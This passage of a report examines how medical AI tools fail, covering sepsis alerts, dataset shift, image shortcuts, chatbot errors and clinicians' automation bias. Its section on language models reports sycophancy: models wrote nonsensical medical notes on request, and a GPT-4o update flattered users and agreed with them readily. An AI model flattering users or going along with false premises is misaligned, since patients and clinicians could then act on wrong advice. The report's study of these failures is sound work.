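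The Sepsis-3 definition also marks onset later than clinicians would start treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. An alert two hours before that point would count as early, but it would come five hours after these clinicians would, on average, have started antibiotics.

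The best-known case of a bad target is software that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. It predicted future health costs as a substitute for health need. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so Black patients' scores were too low. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reported that, at the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of those enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%.

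The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking its accuracy against costs would not have revealed a problem. A clinician might have noticed that some patients with low scores were clearly sicker than others with high scores. The product description can also reveal the problem if the predicted outcome is a bill, an admission or an order rather than an illness.

### Different hospitals, machines and years

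Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the patients it is now used on. The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, was partly an attempt to deal with this by letting hospitals adjust the model to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. The table shows the model's performance when each system set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

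| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The first version of the model had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84, and the second did better on the same patients at every site. But the threshold doesn't transfer between sites. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss well over 40% of its sepsis cases. The model did worst at the two specialist referral centres, where patients are more complicated and more of them develop sepsis after admission.

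Without a blood count, the model also can't give a reliable score in the first hour of a stay. At Michigan, 30% of the sepsis cases met the criteria in that hour with no count available, and the researchers left these patients out of the accuracy figures, as Epic recommends. For a nurse in the emergency department, the absence of an alert in that hour is no evidence that a patient is free of sepsis.

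By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. A doctor who moves between these organisations may see what looks like the same alert and not know that a much weaker model produced it.

For AI that reads medical images, the shift often comes from the equipment. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's mammography AI at two London screening services in 2023. The AI ran without affecting the women's care, using a threshold set on images from 2016. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other for further tests, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. Its AUC was as high as before, at 0.98, but its scores had risen overall. A new threshold reduced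 the recall rates to 6.7% and 10%.

A routine equipment update can distort an AI tool's results. *Impact of different mammography systems on artificial intelligence performance* (2023) describes a commercial AI tool whose recall rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the X-ray machines. According to the accepted manuscript, resetting the tool's threshold cut recalls from 47.7% of women to 13.0%.

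A hospital's patients can also change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before each health system's first Covid-19 case with the three weeks after. The share of patients who triggered an Epic sepsis alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained. The researchers did not check how many of the alerts were right, and some of the increase was reasonable, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker.

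In all three cases, staff could have noticed a jump in how many people the tool flagged. A gradual change is much harder to spot because recall rates already varied widely from week to week, as Kelly and colleagues found. A tool that starts flagging too few patients is even harder to spot, because missing alerts don't prompt complaints.

### What an average leaves out

A single accuracy figure can hide large differences between groups of patients. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model, without local adjustment, on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. At Epic's suggested starting threshold, the model caught 62% of sepsis cases overall, 67% among patients over 69, and only 35% among those under 34.

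The model ranked patients by risk more accurately in the young group (AUC 0.87) than in the oldest group (0.75). But young patients have lower scores, so a threshold that suits the whole hospital is too high for them. The estimate for young patients is rough because only 54 of them had sepsis. Results were similar for men and women and across racial groups, so a fairness check limited to sex and race would have missed the problem. A young patient who looks ill may have sepsis even if the model gives no alert.

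Tuttle and colleagues also found that the result depended heavily on whether they scored whole hospital stays or individual hours. Most published figures give each stay one score, which is the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never developed it, the highest of the whole stay. Counted this way, the AUC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one. But the model makes a new prediction every 15 minutes, and staff have to deal with alerts as they come. When they went through each stay hour by hour and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

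Many hospitals silence an alert for several hours after it first goes off. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUC fell to 0.53, little better than chance. They suspect that early false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis had silenced later alerts that would have been useful. The per-stay figure suits a hospital that wants a daily list of patients to watch, but it is little help in judging whether a particular alert deserves a nurse's time.

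### Shortcuts and unfamiliar pictures

An image model learns whatever features separate the sick from the healthy in its training images, including features that have nothing to do with disease. Dermatologists, for example, often draw on the skin around a mole that worries them. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested an approved melanoma detector on the same moles with and without purple ink beside them, in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*. The detector correctly cleared 84% of the harmless moles without the ink and 46% with it. It had probably learned to associate ink with cancer, because marked moles in the training images were more often cancerous.

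A dermatologist who sees ink in a picture can retake it, but other shortcuts are invisible to the user. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, found that a network could almost always identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was far more common at one of the hospitals, so the network could score well by recognising the hospital, without finding any pneumonia. No doctor could detect this shortcut from one X-ray. It shows up only when someone tests the model at a hospital that took no part in its training.

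Researchers often test image models on cleaner images than clinics produce. In *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings*, Anriot, Yan and colleagues (2026) used 1,117 cases with uneven image quality, deliberately including rare and atypical tumours. They compared 652 physicians with three AI models, which had to choose among nine diagnoses. One model was an older neural network, and the other two were versions of PanDerm, which was trained on about two million skin images. One PanDerm version received only dermoscopic images (magnified close-ups), while the other also received ordinary photographs and patient information.

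| | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Dermatologists with more than 10 years' experience | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, close-ups only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with photographs and patient details | 66.3% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Older neural network | 56.7% |

PanDerm's developers had reported much stronger results on a different task. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that it beat clinicians by 10.2% at detecting early melanoma from a series of images. The two results don't contradict each other, but they show that "better than clinicians" means little unless the task and the clinicians are specified. A junior doctor would have gained accuracy by following PanDerm on the harder cases, while a dermatologist with 15 years' experience would on average have lost a little.

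PanDerm performed worse when it was given more information. Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reports that Anriot and colleagues attributed this partly to photographs that were more complex than those in the training data. Both versions also missed melanomas on the palms, soles and nails, which seem to have been scarce in the training data. Few of the patients had dark skin, so this study can't establish how well the models would perform on it.

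When the task was only to tell benign lesions from malignant ones, the close-up version of the model correctly identified 94% of the benign ones, compared with 65% for physicians, according to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*. The most experienced dermatologists missed the fewest cancers. The cases were harder than those in an ordinary clinic, so all of these figures probably understate everyday accuracy for both doctors and software. A user's best clue that a model's measured accuracy may not apply is an unusual picture: an uncommon body site, a poor photograph, or a kind of skin that was rare in the training images.

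### When the answer key depends on the AI

Every accuracy figure measures how often a model agrees with a reference standard, the answers that researchers treat as correct. If the people preparing that standard see the AI's output first, they may accept some of its mistakes as correct. Suppose a tool is right on 80 of 100 scans, and the people preparing the standard accept five of its 20 errors. The tool then agrees with the standard on 85 scans, so its measured accuracy is 85% instead of 80%. This is a realistic worry because the pathologists in Rosbach's experiment sometimes dropped correct estimates for wrong AI ones.

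A live alert can have the same effect. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders help the patient qualify as a sepsis case, so the alert looks right. Wong, Currey and colleagues warn that this may have inflated their figures for the second Epic version. They found no rise in recorded sepsis after it went live, but this is only somewhat reassuring because alerts from the first version could already have affected the earlier rates. The Boston test is better evidence because staff there never saw the new scores. Its per-stay AUC of 0.86 still fell within the range from the four health systems, so inflation is unlikely to account for most of the second version's good results.

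Neither study measured the size of the inflation. A small experiment shows how much conclusions can depend on the answer key, even one made without AI. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 high-school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays. AI help raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when their answers were scored against a public database's labels. A new panel of one radiologist and two trainees then judged 23 of the images too ambiguous to classify. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could have been due to chance. Most of the apparent benefit came from the ambiguous images, where the AI had steered students towards the database's label.

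The measured rate of overreliance also halved, from 15.6% to 7.8%, even though the students' decisions had not changed. The panel members often disagreed with one another, so their answers were not clearly better than the database's. When experts disagree this much, whether the AI was wrong is partly a matter of opinion.

The diagnoses used to score a model are sometimes incomplete. Google's mammography AI found 91% of cancers when Kelly and colleagues counted only those that screening had caught at the time. When they added cancers found over the next 39 months, the AI had caught 54% of the total, still more than the first human reader's 44%.

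### How large language models fail

No single accuracy figure applies to every question a doctor might ask a chatbot. Its developer may publish exam scores, but accuracy also depends on how the question is worded, what the user leaves out and which version is running. Newer models have replaced most of those in the tests below, and error rates fall quickly between versions, so the kinds of error found in these tests are a better guide to current products than the percentages.

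**Invented details.** An LLM produces plausible text, which may be false. In *Multi-model assurance analysis* (2025), Omar, Sorin and colleagues gave six models 300 short cases, each containing one made-up test, sign or disease. GPT-4o accepted or elaborated on the made-up detail in 53% of its answers, and in 23% when instructed to use only validated information. A specific detail, such as a reference or a dose, is suspect if it appears nowhere else.

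**Changing the wording of a question can change a model's answer.** In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 68 exam questions and replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers". A model that reasoned its way to the answers should have scored about as well, but accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and about 38 for Llama 3.3 70B. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) added a comment from family or friends that played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this made the advice far more likely to change, mostly towards less urgent care. Users can check for this by rephrasing the question.

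Patients' accounts seldom include everything needed for a diagnosis, as exam questions do. *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models in patient interaction tasks* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis 82% of the time from a written summary with multiple-choice options. Its accuracy fell to 49% without the options and to 26% when it had to question a simulated patient. Users should be wary of a confident diagnosis from a chatbot that hasn't asked about the patient's age, medicines or history.

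**Agreement with the user.** Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked models to write notes that made no sense, such as one telling patients to switch from Tylenol to acetaminophen, which is the same drug, for safety. GPT-4 and GPT-4o complied every time. They refused 94% of the requests when the researchers told them that they could refuse and should recall the facts first, so the models evidently had the knowledge. A doctor who types "I think this is pulmonary embolism, do you agree?" learns little from a yes, and would test the model better by asking without suggesting a diagnosis.

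**A model's stated confidence may not track its accuracy.** In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to answer 1,965 clinical questions and rate their confidence in each answer. GPT-4o was right 74% of the time, and its confidence in its correct answers averaged 63%. Qwen2-7B, a much smaller model, was right only 46% of the time, but its confidence in its correct answers averaged 76%. No model's average confidence was more than 5.4 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Wrong answers also read just like right ones, so the user can only check an answer against an outside source.

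**Silent version changes.** On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing its name. The new version flattered users and agreed with them so readily that the company began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. Any medical test of GPT-4o from the month before was done on a different model. A clinician who periodically asks the same few questions with known answers has some chance of noticing a change like this.

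### Questions to answer before relying on a tool

The documents that come with a tool may answer some of these questions. Others need a count from the hospital's own records.

- Which version is running here, and when did the software or the equipment feeding it last change?
- What exactly does it predict: an illness, or a bill, an order or an admission that stands in for one?
- Who decided the right answers when researchers tested it, and had they seen its output?
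- Has anyone tested it in this hospital, on recent patients?
- At the threshold in use here, how many cases does it miss, and how many of its alerts are right?
- How well does it do for patients like this one, in age, skin colour, type of ward and type of illness?
- Does it usually give its warning before the staff have acted, and does it use facts they have already taken into account?
- When does it give no reliable output, so that silence means nothing?
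- Who would notice if it started to flag far more or far fewer patients, and who can switch it off?
- If it is a chatbot, does the answer stay the same when the question is reworded and the user's own guess is left out, and does a source outside the chatbot confirm it?

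## What clinicians do when the advice is wrong

A clinician who knows a tool's general weaknesses can still miss its mistake on a particular patient. Suppose an X-ray shows an early lung cancer, and the software suggests pneumonia. The radiologist may start from pneumonia and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. She may stop looking for other explanations sooner than she would have without the software, or decide that a faint shadow near the collarbone is part of the pneumonia. If the software marks nothing at all, she may take the lack of marks as a sign that the film is normal.

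Researchers have measured anchoring and the effect of silence, and one small experiment used eye tracking to test whether clinicians search less. They have done the least testing on whether clinicians reinterpret ambiguous findings. An experiment that records only a clinician's answer can't show whether the clinician now sees the finding differently or has deferred to the software.

### Anchoring on a number

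Rosbach and colleagues also used their tumour-cell experiment to measure anchoring. In a statistical model of the pathology experts' AI-assisted estimates, the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. On these weights, a pathologist who first estimated the share of tumour cells at 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would end up at about 29%.

Giving weight to a second opinion is usually sensible, and in this experiment it reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit. But they also moved their estimates towards the AI's when the AI's estimate was poor, though not as far.

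The advice looks less helpful when judged by the decision that depends on the estimate. Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so an estimate on the wrong side of 25% can lead to a misleading test result. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the expert's estimate moved across the 25% threshold to the same side as the AI's. That corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times. Some of these changes probably had nothing to do with the AI, because a pathologist who judges the same image twice may say 24% one day and 27% the next. The experiment didn't include a second round without AI, which would have shown how often that happens.

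### Silence and a shorter search

When breast screening software misses a cancer, the reader sees no mark on it. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects readers using a current commercial tool, as Alberdi and colleagues did with older software in 2004. Ten readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and the same 60 with it six weeks later. The tool missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked 14 mammograms that had no cancer.

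Of the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers found a median of 71% when working alone and 39% when using the tool. With the tool, their eyes also settled on slightly fewer points per second (0.44 instead of 0.47). *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that Taib and colleagues interpret this as reduced search effort. A 6% fall seems too small to explain so many missed cancers on its own. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it.

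Surprisingly, the readers did better with the tool on the 14 mammograms it had wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39% of them compared with 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers saw something suspicious when they worked alone, but only two did with the tool. The tool had put three marks on it, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Such low scores may have reassured the readers.

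Everyone did the unaided round first, so the readers may have become more reluctant to recall women for further tests by the second round. That would also explain both results, because recalling fewer women would lower the readers' score on the missed cancers and raise it on the normal mammograms. The experiment supports the idea that readers feel reassured when the AI flags nothing, but the 32-point drop may overstate the effect.

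Directing a reader's attention is also how such a tool helps. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) described another eye-tracking study, in which AI made radiologists more accurate and drew more of their attention to suspicious areas. Paying less attention to the rest of the image does no harm if the cancer is in the area the AI marked.

One response is to lower the tool's threshold so that it misses fewer cancers. Taib and colleagues suggest this on the grounds that readers can dismiss false marks. However, extra marks take time to review. Readers spent a median of 34 seconds on mammograms with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds on those with none.

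### Ambiguous findings

False marks can be hard to dismiss. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans with and without AI. Some of the AI's false alarms were harmless anatomical variations that resemble aneurysms, such as a funnel-shaped widening where a small artery branches off. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such readings as unremarkable without AI, but only seven of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both with and without AI.

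This is consistent with reinterpretation, since the inexperienced readers may have seen a harmless widening as an aneurysm once the AI had marked it. But they may instead have been no surer than before and raised their rating to be safe.

### Wrong labels that shape the evidence

A wrong label can also affect which evidence a doctor collects. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, ran two online experiments with 223 people who said they were physicians. Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified half as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity to it. The participant decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The classification was meaningless because the drug worked equally well or equally badly in both groups.

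In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug was useless. At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Supposedly high sensitivity | Supposedly low sensitivity | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Effective drug:** share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
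| **Effective drug:** rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| **Useless drug:** share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| **Useless drug:** rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

If these had been real patients, many in the "low sensitivity" group would have gone without a drug that worked.

The physicians' choices made the AI's mistake harder to see. With the effective drug, the average participant treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 of the 30 in the other group. About 19 patients in the first group would recover, compared with about 14 in the second, which seems to confirm the labels. To discover the mistake, a participant had to compare recovery rates among treated patients only, which were 70% in both groups. To judge whether the drug worked at all, a participant had to compare treated patients with untreated ones, but the average participant had left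 only about three "high sensitivity" patients untreated.

The AI labels explain only part of the error in the second experiment. Participants rated the useless drug at 47 even for patients whom the AI had classified as unlikely to benefit. Earlier research without AI found that people often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway. The labels account for the further gap of about 20 points between the groups. Neither experiment had a group without labels, so we can't tell whether the AI raised one rating, lowered the other or did both.

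Participants' opinions of the AI did not predict how they used it. In the first experiment, they rated its reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, and those who gave higher ratings did not follow its labels significantly more closely.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the labels could have been reasonable. The disease was unfamiliar, nobody had told the participants that the AI was untested, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This is a fair defence of the first few treatment decisions, but it is less convincing for the final ratings, which participants gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

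### Wrong categories and wrong diagnoses

The largest effects come from an experiment in which radiologists saw a specific answer for each case. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to categorize 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps determine what happens next to the patient. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the researchers had written but presented as an AI system's. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

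| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The 45.5% for the most experienced group is a rough figure because that group had only five people. A wrong category may be only one step from the correct one on the scale, so it does not necessarily mean a missed cancer.

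Discussions of this experiment tend to overlook the underreliance shown in the middle column. When the supposed AI suggested the correct category, radiologists at every level still gave the wrong one in nearly a fifth of cases. Its suggestions were right on 28 of the last 40 mammograms, or 70%. At the rates in the table, inexperienced readers would get about 62% of those 40 right, so they would have done better by accepting every suggestion.

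Chatbot advice can have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran in Pakistan in summer 2025. They gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to work through six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians could consult diagnostic advice from GPT-4o alongside their usual references. For half of them, the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice on three cases.

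Blinded assessors scored each physician's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians who received advice with planted errors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free advice. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time in the first group and 90.5% in the second.

These averages probably understate the effect of a single wrong answer. Three of the six cases in the planted-error group had sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three would be about 23 points instead of 11.6. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been even larger.

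Two other experiments used mistakes made by real models. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones on X-rays of arms and hands. Their model had performed well on its original test images but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations from an Australian hospital, the same score as calling them all normal. Each participant judged three examinations, first alone, then with a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the model, and finally with its diagnosis and percentage confidence. The feedback improved accuracy, except when the model was wrong. It also didn't improve students' accuracy on X-rays that showed an injury or disease. Trust in the AI fell during the experiment, although nobody told participants which answers were right.

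In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 21 clinicians each judged four children's records for signs of autism, two of them with AI help. The software underlined behaviours that matched the diagnostic criteria and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggested diagnosis was wrong, clinicians still in training were never right, while fully trained clinicians were right 66.67% of the time. Both groups were confident whether or not the software was right.

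The 0% is less striking than it looks because it comes from so few cases. Only one set of counts fits all the percentages that Leroy and colleagues give. In that set, the trainees faced wrong advice four times and the trained clinicians six times. The trained clinicians were also right more often when the software was wrong (four out of six) than when it was right (nine out of 16), which is almost certainly chance. The study is a reason to test trainees properly, but it is too small to show how much more vulnerable they are.

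### Experience, time pressure and workload

Experience seems to protect clinicians better against false alarms than against missed findings. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues scored how far readers followed suggestions that were too alarming. The average score was 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers. The aneurysm readers showed the same pattern. But the screening readers who missed so many unmarked cancers had a median of 14 years' experience. Experts can often see that a marked area is harmless, but they have nothing to check when no area is marked. No experiment here compared beginners and experts on missed findings, so beginners might do even worse.

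More experienced pathologists also relied on the AI less. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it). Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up their four levels of experience, so pathologists with more than 15 years in the field scored about 0.18 lower than those with less than five. Those who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less. Those who were more confident after seeing its estimate relied on it more, but this may only mean that people feel surer after agreeing with another estimate.

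In the experiments with the invented drug, physicians with an average of more than ten years' experience made the same mistakes as lay people had in an earlier version. The physicians could not use what they knew about real diseases, and the task depended on keeping track of outcomes, which clinical practice may not teach.

The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues gave the pathologists ten seconds for half of the images. The pathologists abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong AI one as often with the time limit as without it, 19 times in 280. But their reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the limit, and when they did switch to a wrong answer, their final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without the limit. Of two other studies cited by Rosbach and colleagues, one found more reliance on automation under time pressure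 and the other found less. A ten-second countdown is also quite different from the pressure of a long list of waiting patients.

There is even less evidence on workload. Older research found automation bias mainly when people had several tasks at once, which suggests that a busy ward would make it worse. But the bias also appears when people have only one task, and the effort needed to check the output may matter more than how busy they are. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot in a second or two, while a physician checking a chatbot's diagnosis may have to work through the whole case again. None of the experiments above varied workload, so the common belief that tired or overloaded clinicians defer more to AI is plausible but largely untested.

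### Whether bad advice is worse than none

If clinicians are often wrong after receiving wrong advice, that does not prove the advice made them less accurate, especially if the researchers chose hard cases. To find out, an experiment also needs to measure clinicians' accuracy without the advice.

| Experiment | Participants | How often the advice was wrong | Unaided comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
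| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 mammograms | None |
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians | 3 of 6 cases, in one group | None |
| Vinas and colleagues | 223 physicians | The labels were always meaningless | None |
| Taib and colleagues | 10 screening readers | 28 of 60 mammograms | Same readers, six weeks earlier |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | Large errors on about half of 20 images | Same experts, two weeks earlier |
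| Rainey and colleagues | 94 radiographers and students | 9 of 21 examinations | Each participant's first answer |
| Leroy and colleagues | 21 clinicians | 2 of 8 cases | Same cases, other clinicians |

In the Pakistani trial, physicians did worse with flawed advice than with sound advice. The trial can't show that flawed advice was worse than no advice, because every participant had access to the chatbot. Sound advice may have raised scores, which would explain part of the gap. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a US trial in which physicians without an LLM had a median score of 74%. That is close to the 73.3% scored with flawed advice in Pakistan, but the doctors, cases and marking all differed. Without the chatbot, physicians in the Pakistani trial could have scored anywhere from below 73% to above 85%.

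An older experiment, published in 2023 by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, did include unaided cases. In it, 457 US hospital clinicians read written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI they were right 73.0% of the time. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. A deliberately biased model, which for example rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. This is fairly strong evidence that bad advice can make clinicians less accurate than no advice, at least when they judge written cases.

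Much of the remaining disagreement between studies comes from how researchers count errors. The 7% among pathologists is a share of all the estimates they made with AI, including those where the AI was right. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with breast imaging residents, uses a looser definition that counts any answer matching the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias.

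### Whether a colleague's mistake would do the same

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study how doctors reach diagnoses, object to calling these results automation bias. They argue that any wrong information can mislead a doctor, including a colleague's mistaken opinion. An experiment would have to compare how doctors respond to the same wrong advice from a machine and from a person to show a bias towards automation.

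Sánchez describes a 2021 study by Gaube and colleagues in which physicians received identical wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. In the lay version of the invented-drug experiment, participants also followed the false labels, even though the researchers had not attributed them to AI. The Danish GPs studied by Huang and colleagues gave an AI result less weight than an equally accurate dipstick result. That experiment did not specifically test wrong advice, but its result is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to favour machines.

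The objection is therefore probably right about most of the experiments above, which show that clinicians follow wrong advice but not that they follow it because it comes from a machine. The reason matters less for patients, who are harmed either way, and it is not part of the definition of overreliance. Even if an AI tool is no more persuasive than a colleague, it can do more damage, because the same software may repeat a mistake in hundreds of hospitals, while a mistaken colleague misleads only the people who ask.

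If clinicians rely too much on advice from any source, warning them about AI may mostly make them reject more AI advice, both good and bad. Teaching them to test any second opinion would be more useful.

### From planted errors to ordinary practice

Researchers plant many errors because studying rare ones would require thousands of cases. This exaggerates the total harm. If the mammography readers behaved the same way with a tool that was wrong in 5% of cases instead of 30%, inexperienced readers would choose the right category about 77% of the time instead of 62%, and very experienced readers about 80% instead of 71%.

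But clinicians may behave differently when errors are rare. Users soon notice that a tool is wrong half the time, and the radiographers' trust fell within three examinations. Someone who has seen a tool succeed a thousand times may have stopped checking it. Paola Clauser, a radiologist quoted by Hall, warns that even experienced readers who are used to a good system might not notice if an update made it worse. Experiments with many errors could therefore underestimate how likely clinicians are to accept each error, while overestimating how many errors they meet in practice.

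Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, criticise reliance experiments more broadly. Most treat reliance as a choice between accepting and rejecting an answer, but a clinician may follow part of a recommendation or use it as a prompt to think again. The experiments also tend to show the advice just before the decision, whereas in a hospital it may arrive after the doctor has placed the order, when it can't change much. And they usually stop at the diagnosis, so accepting a wrong one counts as an error, even though on a ward the same advice might lead to a blood test or an early follow-up that reveals the mistake.

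These are good reasons not to treat a percentage from a written case as a rate of patient harm, but they don't show that the harm is smaller. Clinicians have more chances to catch a mistake in real work, but they are also interrupted, and a wrong diagnosis in the notes can mislead the next doctor. Sivaraman and colleagues propose keeping measures of reliance, but using them in more realistic settings and looking at what happens to the patient.

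The best evidence from a tool in real use comes from breast screening, and it is reassuring. In a Swedish trial reviewed by Sánchez, nearly 106,000 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard two readers. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. If readers had often overlooked cancers they would otherwise have caught because the AI did not mark them, more cancers should have appeared between screening rounds. Slightly fewer appeared, 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI compared with 1.76 without it, though the difference could be due to chance. Readers may still have missed some cancers this way, but the cancers the AI helped them find evidently made up for those losses. The trial tested one AI system in one national programme, so a weaker tool might not do as well.

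There is much less evidence about other uses. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, had received its first claims in which AI was a possible factor. That does not establish whether a clinician followed bad advice, ignored good advice or would have made the same mistake alone. To find out how often each happens, a hospital would have to record what the clinician thought before seeing the AI's output and what they finally decided, then check both against what turned out to be wrong with the patient.

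## What patients and other lay users do with AI health advice

A patient with chest pain who asks a chatbot what to do has to choose which facts to include, which is normally part of a doctor's job. She may leave out last week's long flight because she doesn't know that long flights raise the risk of a blood clot in the lungs, but a doctor would probably ask about recent travel. Clinicians also learn to put a patient's information into a standard format. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* gives this as a reason why LLMs may help clinicians with diagnosis more readily than patients.

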